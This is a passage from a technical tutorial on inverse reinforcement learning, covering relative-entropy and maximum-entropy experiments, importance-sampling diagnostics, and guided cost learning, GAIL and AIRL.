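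The racetrack was a simplified car-racing simulator with 5,100 states, each a position and a velocity. The driver could speed up or slow down along either axis, or do nothing. These actions worked 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for trying to leave the track. The learner had ten 40-step demonstrations and three features: the finish line, driving off the track, and a constant.

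Boularias and colleagues compared four methods:

- relative entropy, with trajectories from a uniformly random policy;
- maximum entropy, with transition probabilities learned from random trajectories;
- a maximum-margin method that ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm, SARSA, after every change to the reward;
- plain copying, which chose the expert's most common action in the nearest demonstrated states.

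The relative-entropy and maximum-entropy methods both recovered a reward close to the true one, and their policies were nearly optimal. The maximum-margin method did worse because SARSA needed many trials. Copying became optimal after about 100 demonstrations, ten times as many as the other methods had.

The racetrack was a fairly easy test. The constant feature has the same count in every trajectory of a given length, so its weight can't be learned from the data, and the learner had only two weights to find. The researchers also gave maximum entropy the list of possible next states for every action, so it only had to learn how often actions succeed. The unreliable controls could have caused problems for both methods. If braking works one time in five and saves 5 units of reward when it does, it is worth 1 on average, but the trajectory formula values it at 3.4. With so few features, this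 overestimate apparently did little harm.

The second test again used ten demonstrations, this time on a 50 × 50 grid with a reward of 1 in the upper-right corner. A third of the other cells, chosen at random, had a reward of −1, and the rest had zero. Moves succeeded 70% of the time, and each trajectory started in a random cell and lasted 100 steps. Maximum entropy with a learned model did not learn that the goal was valuable, and its policy had an average reward of zero. Relative entropy recovered a reward similar to the true one from only ten random trajectories.

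Boularias and colleagues attribute the failure to the learned model, which was inaccurate because of the random starting cells. This is plausible, because ten trajectories contain 1,000 moves and the grid has about 10,000 combinations of cell and action, so the model had no data on at least nine-tenths of them. The failure is therefore evidence against planning with a badly learned model rather than against maximum entropy, which would not have had this problem with the true dynamics.

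The success is harder to interpret, partly because the paper doesn't specify the grid's features. A random walk of 100 steps seldom reaches one particular corner of a grid this size, so probably none of the ten samples reached the goal. If the goal had its own feature and the slack was small, that feature's weight would have risen for as long as training continued, so its sign would be right but its size would mean little.

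The third test was ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Both the state (positions and velocities) and the action (the acceleration of the cup) are continuous, so the researchers did not compare their method with those that need a model. They recorded 17 human attempts with motion capture and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. The 290 features were 29 quantities, such as the distance between ball and cup, each measured in ten overlapping time windows.

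To test the reward, they ran a local policy search in a simulator, starting from the other seven recordings, slightly altered so that the ball missed the cup. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a catch every time, while the maximum-margin method needed more samples. This is the most impressive of the three results, since the decision problem could not be solved exactly. But the figures average only three runs, and each search began close to a successful movement. In addition, one of the features was "the ball is in the cup", which is nearly the goal of the game. A comparison with a hand-written reward using only that feature would have shown how much the others contributed.

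None of these tests involved a physical robot. Guided cost learning, a later method that researchers tested on one, adapts the sampling policy as the reward changes.

### Learning strategy from table tennis

*Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Muelling, Boularias and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to people. Seven participants, five of whom rarely played, each faced the same skilled opponent three times. In one game both sides cooperated, in another the participant competed while the opponent returned the ball "nicely", and in the third both played to win. Cameras tracked the ball and the players' upper bodies. Only one participant won the fully competitive game, taking 41 of 75 rallies, and was treated as the expert. The expert's competitive rallies were the demonstrations, and the other participants' rallies and the expert's cooperative game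 were the samples.

The researchers fitted the reward once for each non-expert, leaving out that person's rallies and 20 of the expert's. They then compared the average reward per stroke in the two held-out sets, ignoring the feature for winning or losing the rally because it would have made the comparison too easy.

| Player | Points won–lost, competitive game | Average reward below the expert's |
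|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 13–33 | 0.70 |
| Naive 2 | 17–33 | 0.11 |
| Naive 3 | 10–33 | 0.60 |
| Naive 4 | 5–33 | 0.80 |
| Naive 5 | 17–33 | 0.42 |
| Skilled 1 | 20–33 | 0.31 |
| Expert, playing cooperatively | – | 0.55 |

The expert's competitive play had the highest reward in every comparison, and players who won more points generally had rewards closer to the expert's. Across the six who lost, the correlation between points won and the gap in reward is −0.83. Naive 2 is the exception, with a smaller gap than the skilled player who scored more points. Muelling and colleagues suggest that Naive 2 may have chosen good shots but executed them badly, or that the features don't capture a difference between this player and the expert.

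The largest weights suggest that the expert played diagonally to the opponent's backhand, which drew the opponent to one side, and then placed the ball far from the racket. Distance from the racket across the width of the table added about 0.08 to the expert's average lead, but about 0.40 on the stroke just before the end of a rally. Two maximum-margin methods gave the most important features weights similar to those from relative entropy. The results differed for some minor features, including whether it is good to land the ball far from the opponent along the length of the table.

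Muelling and colleagues chose a uniform reference distribution, but their baseline is in effect the pooled behaviour in the non-expert data. Their sample weights omit the factor 1/π(τ), which is equivalent to setting U equal to π. They could hardly have included it, since nobody knows the probability that a person will play a given shot. The learned reward weights therefore describe what set the expert apart from the non-expert data. This comparison is arguably more useful for studying what makes a player good, but a tactic that everyone used would get little weight, however useful it was.

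The study had one expert and one opponent, so the strategy may be specific to that pair. It used rackets chosen to prevent spin, which is a large part of the real game, and the model leaves out the opponent's habits and weaknesses. Muelling and colleagues used the reward only to score players, which doesn't require a solver. Training a table-tennis robot on that reward would require a solver and a real or simulated opponent for the robot to practise against.

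## Choosing the sampling policy and spotting failure

With a good sampling policy, a few dozen trajectories may be enough, but a bad one may require more than anyone could collect. It is also not always obvious when a fit has failed.

### Bias, variance and the ideal sampler

Statisticians call the estimate Σ wⱼ f(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ self-normalised importance sampling, because the same samples supply both the numerator and the denominator. Dividing by Σ wⱼ biases the estimate. In the two-step example with θ = ln 3 and a fair coin as both baseline and sampler, the true expected count is 1.5. With a single sample, the weight cancels and the estimate is that sample's count, which averages 1. The estimate averages 1.23 with two samples and about 1.495 with 100. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) notes that the bias typically becomes negligible as the sample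 grows. Random error shrinks more slowly, and with 100 samples the standard error is 0.065, about 14 times the bias.

Both errors depend on how uneven the weights are. Let ρ be the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. It equals 1 if all weights are the same and is larger otherwise. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues prove in *Importance Sampling* (2015) that, with N samples, the bias is at most 12ρ/N and the mean squared error at most 4ρ/N for any quantity between −1 and 1.

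Each weight corrects for the difference between the sampler and the fitted model, so all weights are equal only if the sampler draws from the fitted model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this sampler as optimal but hard to obtain. With deterministic dynamics, drawing from the model requires the soft policy, which is what the solver would compute. Anyone who had that policy could count its features directly.

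*Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025) points out that the best sampler for one fixed quantity, such as the average of a single feature, can differ significantly from the target distribution. In the two-step example, the best sampler for the average number of right moves produces "left, left" one time in six instead of one in sixteen, because a trajectory so far from the average has a large effect on the estimate. This lowers the variance by 16%, which is hardly worth pursuing when there are many features and θ keeps changing.

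### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

ESS = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ².

If k samples have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, ESS is k. Of the ten fair-coin trajectories from the previous section, three have no right moves, five have one and two have two. At θ = ln 3, each trajectory in these groups has weight 1, 3 or 9 respectively. The ten weights add up to 36 and their squares to 210, so ESS is 36²/210, or about 6.2.

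For large batches, ESS is close to N/ρ, so the useful fraction of the samples is about 1/ρ. In a version of the example with H moves instead of two, each move under a fair-coin sampler multiplies the weight by 3 or 1 with equal probability. The average factor is 2 and the average squared factor is 5, so the useful fraction for one move is 2²/5 = 0.8. The moves are independent, so the fraction for H moves is 0.8^H.

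| Moves | Sampler goes right 50% of the time | 80% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 97% | 12% |
| 10 | 11% | 86% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 46% | 1 in 10²³ |

The fitted model moves right 75% of the time, so the 80% sampler differs from it only slightly at each move and still works well after 50 moves. The fair coin works reasonably well for two moves but very poorly for 50. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the same collapse in statistics, where the largest normalised weight tends to one unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

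Long trajectories are a problem only if they make the log weights vary more from sample to sample. If only the first two of 50 moves affected the return, the fraction would still be 64%. Boularias and colleagues recovered a good reward on their grid from ten random trajectories of 100 steps. A rough calculation suggests that under the true reward, one or two of those ten would have most of the weight, so the estimated feature counts were probably poor. Apparently a reward can sometimes produce a good policy even if the estimates behind it are bad, but this isn't reliable.

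### A more lenient rule, and why it differs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that variance exaggerates the number of samples needed. They prove that the number is roughly the exponential of the relative entropy of the target from the sampler, as long as the log weights stay fairly close to their average. For the fair-coin sampler, each move contributes

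0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.131.

Fifty moves give 6.54, and e^6.54 is about 700. The effective-sample-size calculation says that 70,000 samples are worth only one.

The rules differ because the variance rule squares the weights and the relative-entropy rule takes their logarithms. The trajectories that contribute most to the average squared weight have about 45 right moves out of 50. The fair coin almost never produces them, and even the fitted model reaches 45 less than 1% of the time. Missing them hardly changes the expected count, yet they dominate ρ. The logarithm turns a weight of a million into about 14, so these trajectories matter much less to the relative-entropy rule. If the log weights under the sampler follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the relative-entropy rule gives e^(σ²/2) samples and the variance rule gives its square, e^(σ²). For rare events caused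 by small noise, however, *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) found that the two approaches give sample sizes that grow at the same rate.

Stopping at 700 samples would be a mistake, because the theorem leaves a margin that depends on how much the log weight varies between trajectories drawn from the target. Here the log weight has a standard deviation of 3.4, which is a factor of 29 in the weight, so one standard deviation above 700 is 20,000 samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition in the limit, which is that for a draw from the target, the ratio of target to sampler probability must become negligible compared with the number of samples. When the log ratio has a bell-shaped distribution, as it does over many independent moves, the margin in the exponent has to grow faster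 than the spread of that distribution.

The example shows what goes wrong without the margin. The demonstrations average 37.5 right moves, but a batch of 700 fair-coin trajectories has about a 10% chance of containing one with 38 or more. In the other 90% of batches, every sampled count is below the demonstrated average, and no reward weight can make up the difference. With 20,000 samples, the chance that every count falls short drops to about 5%.

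### When the samples miss the demonstrated behaviour

Suppose that four sampled trajectories in the two-step example have 0, 0, 1 and 1 right moves. With a fair-coin baseline and sampler, the estimated count is

2e^θ / (2 + 2e^θ) = e^θ / (1 + e^θ),

which is below 1 for every θ. The demonstrations average 1.5, so the gradient never falls below 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ passes 50 after about 100 updates and keeps going. The correct value is 1.10.

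This can easily happen, since four trajectories sampled by fair coin flips have a 32% chance of including none that goes right twice. The effective sample size (ESS) doesn't clearly reveal the problem. As θ grows, the two samples with a right move each approach half the total weight, so the ESS approaches 2 out of 4, which looks acceptable.

A weighted average with positive weights lies between the smallest and largest values. The demonstrated average must therefore lie strictly inside the range of the sampled counts for θ to have a finite solution. The exception is when all the sampled counts equal the demonstrated average, in which case any θ works. θ also diverges when every demonstration goes right twice, as in an earlier example, but there the exact method has the same problem. Here the samples cause the problem, so collecting more demonstrations won't help.

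With several features, some set of non-negative weights on the sampled routes, adding up to 1, must reproduce all the demonstrated averages at once. Checking each feature's range separately can miss a failure. Suppose the sampler finds only the evening driver's two routes home, one of 10 minutes with 4 hard turns and one of 13 minutes with 1. If the demonstrations average 12 minutes and 3 turns, both averages are within range. But minutes plus turns total 14 on both sampled routes and 15 in the demonstrations, so no weighting of the two routes can match. A standard linear-programming routine can check the full condition before fitting begins.

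The condition gets harder to satisfy as features are added. Boularias and colleagues used 290 features in their ball-in-a-cup test, and the smallest batch they tried had 100 trajectories. A hundred sampled points span at most 99 dimensions, so they generally can't match 290 independent features exactly. The slack then has to cover the mismatch, and its size affects the answer. With counts of 0, 0, 1 and 1, a slack of 0.6 makes the fit stop at an expected count of 0.9, which gives θ = ln 9, or about 2.20. This is finite but twice the correct value.

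### Noise around the demonstrations

The simplest sampling policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Its action probabilities are known, and it can in principle produce any trajectory, but it is unlikely to complete a task that needs a long sequence of coordinated moves.

An alternative is to start from a demonstration and add noise. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011) does this using path-integral control, which applies to systems where random noise enters through the same channels as the controls. If the cost of using each control is inversely proportional to the noise in that control, the probability of a path under the optimal policy is exponential in minus its cost, as in the maximum-entropy model, but for continuous motion.

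Aghasadeghi and Bretl's procedure starts with one demonstrated movement, described by a short list of parameters, and perturbs the parameters to produce 50 variations. It fits the cost weights to make the demonstration as probable as possible within a set containing the demonstration and its variations. It then solves a control problem to find the best path under the fitted cost, adds this path to the set, and fits again, so every round still requires solving a control problem. In a simulation of a point moving in two dimensions, with six features, the recovered cost improved from round to round. Aghasadeghi and Bretl call the results preliminary and left comparisons with other methods to future work.

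If the sample set includes the demonstrations, the demonstrated average can't fall outside the sampled range, but it can lie on the edge. If a single demonstration has the lowest cost of any path in the set, scaling up the weights makes it ever more probable, and the fit diverges unless something limits the weights. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) developed a related path-integral method for robot arms and report that it outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *inverse optimal control*, the method penalizes the weights to select features and keeps the objective convex. It also requires only that each demonstration be better than its close neighbours, not that it be the best possible movement.

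Path-integral methods of this kind usually count every sample equally. Leaving out the importance weights makes the noise distribution the baseline, as in the table-tennis study. The practical reason for leaving them out is that they can be very uneven. If independent Gaussian noise perturbs seven joints at each of 50 steps, correcting for those 350 perturbations adds a term with a standard deviation of about 13 to the log weight, so one trajectory would usually get almost all the weight. But without the correction, the more closely the sampler reproduces the demonstrated counts, the less reward is left to learn.

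Local samples can also miss whole kinds of behaviour. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) compared their method, which generates each new sample by solving the control problem for the current cost, with two methods that began with 20 noisy copies of a demonstration. The task was to steer a simulated point to a goal past one, four or five obstacles. Their method converged in six, two and two rounds respectively. One of the other two methods never learned to avoid the obstacles. The second ended with very large weights, which Mehrdad and colleagues attribute to its stopping rule, and on one map its trajectories got stuck behind the obstacles.

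This is some evidence for more informative samples, but the test did not isolate the sampler's effect. Mehrdad and colleagues' method also checks each step before accepting it, penalises large weights and adds shortened copies of the trajectories, and it failed when they removed these parts. It also puts a solver back into the loop, which is practical for a moving point but might not be for a harder problem.

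### Planners and mixtures

In driving, engineers often already have a planner that proposes candidate paths. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses one to learn separate rewards for aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. For each recorded trajectory, the planner generates candidates from the same starting state. Each candidate combines a fourth-degree polynomial for motion along the road with a fifth-degree polynomial for motion across it. The partition function is then a sum over the candidates. *Planning on the fast lane* (2020) also applies path-integral reward learning to driving, using a neural network to infer the reward weights.

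A planner's candidate trajectories look like real driving, unlike random steering. But Wang and colleagues, too, don't correct for how the candidates are generated, so the planner's settings affect the learned reward. Doubling the number of gentle lane changes among the candidates changes their total probability as much as adding ln 2 to the return of each. The sum over candidates also leaves out the human's own trajectory, so if human drivers are consistently smoother than every candidate, the weight on smoothness grows without limit.

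Wang and colleagues trained driving policies on the learned rewards. The policies reached their goal in 91% of test runs and collided in 7%. These figures depend on the later training as much as on the reward, so they are weak evidence of whether the candidates were well chosen.

Using a mixture of samplers avoids relying on a single one. Suppose that for ten moves, half of the trajectories come from a policy that goes right 80% of the time and half from one that goes right 20% of the time. If each weight uses the probability under the policy that produced the trajectory, the trajectories from the second policy ruin the estimate, and the useful fraction is about 0.005%. If each weight uses the average of the two policies' probabilities, the useful fraction is at least 43%. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, describe both weightings and say that the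 second always performs better when the normalising constant is known. The dynamics still cancel because they contribute the same factor to both probabilities.

In general, if a fraction α of the trajectories comes from a good sampler, adding trajectories from other samplers can increase ρ by a factor of at most 1/α. Including a broad policy in the mixture is therefore a low-risk safeguard. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses such "defensive" mixtures, in which a small fixed share of the samples comes from a safe fallback distribution.

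For most problems, it probably makes sense to start with a planner or a noisy policy that stays near the demonstrations, and to draw 10% or 20% of the trajectories from a broader policy. The team should record the probability of every action when it is sampled, since reconstructing it later may be impossible.

### Exploring on real equipment

Random actions are harmless on a grid, but they may break a robot arm's gearbox, and they are unacceptable on a public road. They also take time. At one minute per trial, including the reset, 1,000 trials take about 17 hours and 70,000 take about seven weeks nonstop. Wang and colleagues cite the time and cost of field testing as reasons to test self-driving cars in simulation.

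Exploring only with a policy known to be safe can leave a dangerous gap in the reward. Suppose one feature counts collisions, and neither the demonstrations nor the samples contain any. The gradient for that feature is always zero, so its weight stays at zero and the reward doesn't directly penalise collisions. If a few samples do contain collisions, the weight gets the right sign, but it would fall without limit if the slack didn't stop it, because the demonstrated count of zero is at the edge of the feature's range. The data don't show how bad a collision is in either case.

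A simulator can supply crashes safely, but the sampled trajectories then follow the simulator's dynamics, so those must be close to the real ones. For truly unacceptable outcomes, it is better to write the penalty or prohibition by hand.

### What the usual diagnostics can miss

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so, as Elvira and colleagues point out, the formula does not account for bias or for which feature one wants to estimate. When estimating the number of right moves with the fair-coin sampler, the true effective size of a large batch is 89% of its actual size at two moves, while the formula gives 64%. At ten moves, the true figure is 6% and the formula gives 11%.

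The formula also can't return less than 1, however bad the sampler is. For 1,000 fair-coin trajectories of 50 moves, N/ρ is 0.014, but the formula typically returns between 2 and 15 when applied to a batch, because the batch is missing the trajectories that would have lowered the result. Elvira and colleagues found the same kind of overestimate when they sampled from a bell curve with the wrong centre, and it grew as that curve moved further from the target curve.

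Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate a similar problem with the estimated variance. In a test equivalent to 100 fair-coin moves and a target that goes right 70% of the time, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large. They suspect that self-normalised versions may have the same flaw, but have no proof. They suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, and accepting the sample size if this is below a threshold such as 1%. (No batch of fewer than 100 samples can pass.)

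They also give a counterexample to their own test, which a combination lock illustrates. Suppose only one of the about one million possible sequences of 20 left-or-right moves opens the lock, and half of the demonstrations open it. A thousand random trajectories will almost certainly all fail. If they do, their weights are equal, so ESS is at its maximum of 1,000 and the largest weight is 0.1%. Two independent batches like this would agree exactly. Only the range of counts reveals the problem, because every sample has zero openings while the demonstrations average 0.5.

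### A checklist

The first two checks need to use the final θ. If the sampler is the baseline, all weights are equal at θ = 0, so the effective sample size starts at its maximum and usually falls during fitting.

| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | A handful of samples, or a tiny fraction of the batch | Move the sampler closer to the demonstrations. More samples help only if the useful fraction is not minute. |
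| Largest weight | More than about 1% of the total, averaged over several batches | Look at the trajectory. If it is good behaviour that the sampler rarely produces, add a policy that produces it more often, and use mixture weights. |
| Range of counts | No set of non-negative weights reproduces the demonstrated counts, or the counts lie at the edge | Add samples beyond the demonstrated counts, or merge features. Use slack for small mismatches, and report its size. |
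| Growth of θ | Some weights keep rising or falling after the others have settled | If the range check fails, collect new samples. If the demonstrations themselves are extreme, penalise large weights. |
| Independent batches | Two batches give clearly different θ | Collect more samples until the difference is small compared with the uncertainty from the demonstrations. |

The last remedy also indicates when to stop sampling. In the two-step example, 100 fair-coin samples give θ a standard error of about 0.17, so estimates from two such batches typically differ by about 0.2. Having only four demonstrations gives θ a standard error of 0.82, so time is better spent recording a fifth demonstration than drawing more samples.

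## Adapting the sampler while the reward is learned

The ideal sampling policy is the one the fitted model would follow, and nobody knows that policy until the fit is finished. One way round this is to start with an ordinary sampler and improve it each time the reward improves. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, developed an algorithm of this kind for robot arms. (They learn a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.)

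### Sample, update, improve, repeat

Guided cost learning starts from a random controller or from one that tracks the average demonstration. It then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy a few times (five in the simulated tests), and add the trajectories to a pool that also holds all the earlier ones.
2. Update the reward on the pool, using importance weights.
3. Improve the policy a little against the new reward.

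The result is both a reward and a policy.

A 50-move version of the two-step example shows why gradual change helps. The demonstrator goes right 75% of the time, and for a model that does the same, a fair-coin sampler has a useful fraction of 1 in 70,000. But fitting starts at θ = 0, where the model is itself a fair coin and all the weights are equal. Suppose the reward updates move the model to 60% right, then 70%, then 75%, and the sampler is adjusted to match the model after each update. Just before each adjustment, the useful fraction is 14%, 13% and 55%, respectively.

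In step 3, the policy maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus. With deterministic dynamics, the optimal policy produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return), so all the weights are equal. When outcomes are random, the weights still favour lucky trajectories, so adapting the sampler doesn't remove the trajectory formula's optimism.

The policy step is model-based, but it doesn't need known dynamics. At each time step, the algorithm fits a linear approximation of the dynamics to recent trajectories and solves the resulting control problem with a standard method. The approximation holds only near those trajectories, so the algorithm limits the relative entropy of the new policy with respect to the old one. This limit also keeps the policy from overfitting to a poor early estimate of the reward.

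### Weights for a mixed pool

After k rounds, the pool contains trajectories from k policies. If qᵢ(τ) is the probability of τ under the policy of round i, each trajectory gets the factor

zⱼ = 1 / [(q₁(τⱼ) + … + q_k(τⱼ)) / k].

These are the mixture weights described earlier, and they allow the algorithm to reuse old trajectories. With N demonstrations and M trajectories in the pool, the estimated log-likelihood is

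ℓ = (1/N) Σ r(demonstration i) − log [(1/M) Σ zⱼ exp(r(τⱼ))],

where r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory.

A flexible reward can raise the first term without limit by rewarding the demonstrations and nothing in the pool. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often with small batches, and prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the pool. The sum inside the logarithm is then at least zᵢ exp(r(demonstration i)) for every demonstration, so ℓ can't exceed the average of log(M/zᵢ), whatever the reward.

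In the two-step example, four samples with 0, 0, 1 and 1 right moves sent θ to infinity. Adding four demonstrations with 1, 1, 2 and 2 right moves, and using mixture weights, gives a finite estimate of θ = 1.65, which is still well above the correct 1.10.

The mixture weights depend on the probability of each trajectory under the demonstrator's policy, which is unknown. Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the demonstrations and use its density instead.

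They tested this approximation on a simulated point mass that moves to a target from four starting positions, with 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. With the true densities for the demonstrations, the learned trajectories had a relative entropy of 231 from the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps. With the Gaussian estimate it was 273, so the approximation made the result only a little worse. They call 231 very close, but it averages 2.3 per step, the relative entropy between two equally wide bell curves whose centres are just over two standard deviations apart.

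Dropping the importance weights gave trajectories with about the right average but far too much variation. The two-step example suggests why. Without weights, the sampler acts as the baseline, so its odds of going right, multiplied by e^θ, must equal 3. Training the sampler on that reward makes its odds e^θ. If the sampler changes gradually, its odds and e^θ both settle at √3, so θ is 0.55, half the correct value, and the sampler goes right 63% of the time instead of 75%. In the point-mass test, removing the entropy bonus instead of the weights gave about the right average but no variation.

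### Two penalties for a flexible reward

Finn and colleagues represented the cost with neural networks that had roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks, and trained them on a few dozen demonstrations. They argue that penalising large parameters is often not enough, because equal changes to two parameters can affect the cost very differently. They penalise two patterns in the cost itself.

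The first penalty applies to sudden changes in slope. If c(xₜ) is the cost of the state at time t, it adds up

[(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

along each trajectory. The second is for tasks with a definite end, such as putting a plate in a rack, and should make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration. The published formula,

[max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²,

is weaker than that description, because it is zero unless the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step. A plus sign before the 1 would require a fall at every step.

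In simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, the slope penalty improved performance in all four settings tested, and the robot never got the peg into the hole without it. The second penalty helped in three of the four.

### Plates and almonds

The main test used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. In one task it had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. In the other it had to pour 15 almonds into a cup that it could locate only by camera, and the score was the share of almonds that landed in the cup. People provided 20 to 30 demonstrations per task by guiding the arm. (A hand-written cost for the dish task had produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate.)

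For comparison, the researchers ran relative-entropy learning with the same kind of network and a fixed sampler that roughly tracked the average demonstration.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy, fixed sampler | Guided cost learning, policy from training | Guided cost learning, new policy for the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
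| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

The number of samples doesn't explain the difference. For the dish task, the fixed sampler had 100 trajectories and guided cost learning had 90. For pouring, the fixed sampler had at least as many as guided cost learning. In the simulated tasks, giving the fixed samplers more trajectories generally didn't help.

The likely explanation is that a network can assign high reward to behaviour that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the samples. A fixed sampler near the demonstrations never produces that behaviour, so nothing corrects the mistake, and a policy later trained on the finished reward learns the behaviour. An adaptive sampler produces it during fitting, and the next reward update lowers its reward.

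This is good evidence against using a fixed, narrow sampler with a flexible reward and about 100 trajectories. It is much weaker evidence against the method Boularias and colleagues published in 2011, which used a linear reward, hand-made features and up to 1,000 trajectories. One of those features could mark success directly, while the PR2 had to learn to recognize success from positions, velocities and camera features. An affine cost (a weighted sum of these inputs plus a constant, all squared) failed at pouring with both samplers, so adapting the sampler can't make up for a reward that is too simple for the task.

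The 84.7% also includes an advantage unrelated to the quality of the reward, since guided cost learning's policy was trained on the new cup position while the reward was still changing. The 10% for relative-entropy learning comes from a policy trained after the reward was learned. The comparable figure for guided cost learning is 34%, or about 5 of the 15 almonds, compared with 1.5 for relative-entropy learning.

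Finn and colleagues acknowledge that for complex motions the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is sensible if the goal is only to perform the task, such as pouring almonds into a cup, but it leaves no reward to reuse.

### A classifier with the same gradient

Guided cost learning alternates between updating the reward to separate demonstrations from samples and updating the policy to make them harder to separate. Generative adversarial networks have the same structure. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an item is real. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) prove in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that the two methods can be identical.

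If real trajectories have probability p(τ) and generated ones q(τ), the best possible discriminator is p / (p + q). The sampler's q is known, so only p needs learning. Using the maximum-entropy model for p gives a discriminator of fixed form:

D(τ) = [exp(r(τ)) / Z] / [exp(r(τ)) / Z + q(τ)].

Here Z is just another number to learn. Training minimises the usual classification loss, which is the average of −log D over demonstrations plus the average of −log(1 − D) over samples. Write m(τ) for the average of exp(r(τ))/Z and q(τ), and E_mix for an average over an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. Apart from terms that don't depend on r or Z, the loss is

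log Z − E_demo[r] + 2 E_mix[log m].

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_mix[exp(r) / m],

which is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, with mixture weights. The derivative with respect to θ is

−E_demo[∂r/∂θ] + E_mix[(exp(r) / m) · ∂r/∂θ] / Z.

For a linear reward, this is the weighted sample feature counts minus the demonstrated feature counts. A step that improves the classifier therefore also increases the estimated likelihood. The only difference from guided cost learning as tested on the robot is that the current model, exp(r)/Z, replaces the Gaussian estimate of the demonstrator's density.

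The generator's objective matches too. A policy that maximises the average of log D − log(1 − D) maximises the average of r(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z, which is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus the constant log Z.

In the two-step example with θ = ln 3 and a fair-coin sampler, D is 0.69 for "right, right" and 0.20 for "left, left". Once the sampler goes right 75% of the time, D is 1/2 for all four trajectories, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The reward can still be recovered, because D = 1/2 means r(τ) = log q(τ) + log Z. For "right, right" this is log(9/16) + log 16 = 2 ln 3, the correct return.

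### Matching behaviour without a reusable reward

An ordinary discriminator has no such structure. At the optimum it also outputs 1/2 everywhere, and nothing in it then distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Ho and Ermon (2016) accept this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* because they want only the policy.

Their argument uses the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. They show that learning a reward by maximum causal entropy, and then training a policy on it, amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The penalty on the reward determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty and unlimited data, the two occupancy measures match exactly.

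In this picture, the nested algorithms work on the dual problem, adjusting the rewards as Lagrange multipliers, while Ho and Ermon adjust the policy directly. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains an unrestricted discriminator on single state-action pairs and trains the policy to fool it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a multiple of the policy's entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two distributions' relative entropies from their midpoint. Osa and colleagues don't fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because it doesn't recover the reward.

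GAIL imitates experts well. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), it scored 1,359 with a simulated four-legged "ant", compared with the expert's 1,538. The adversarial version of guided cost learning, which classifies whole trajectories, scored only 461. Fu and colleagues found that it overfitted easily, which is unsurprising because 50 demonstrations give a classifier of whole trajectories only 50 positive examples.

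### Recovering a reward one step at a time

Fu and colleagues therefore apply the fixed form to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

At the optimum, D is 1/2, so f(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π is the expert's policy. In the causal model, this equals the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Maximising f together with entropy reproduces the expert's policy, so f is a valid reward for the original environment, but it is little more than a copy of that policy. For example, if a driver turns left at a junction because home is that way, f rewards the left turn, and it still does so if roadworks later block the road beyond the junction.

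Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits f into two learned parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Adding γh(s′) − h(s) to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because these terms cancel along a trajectory except at the ends. With deterministic dynamics and a true reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). In the fitted model, g can therefore represent the reward and h the value function, and only g is needed in the new environment.

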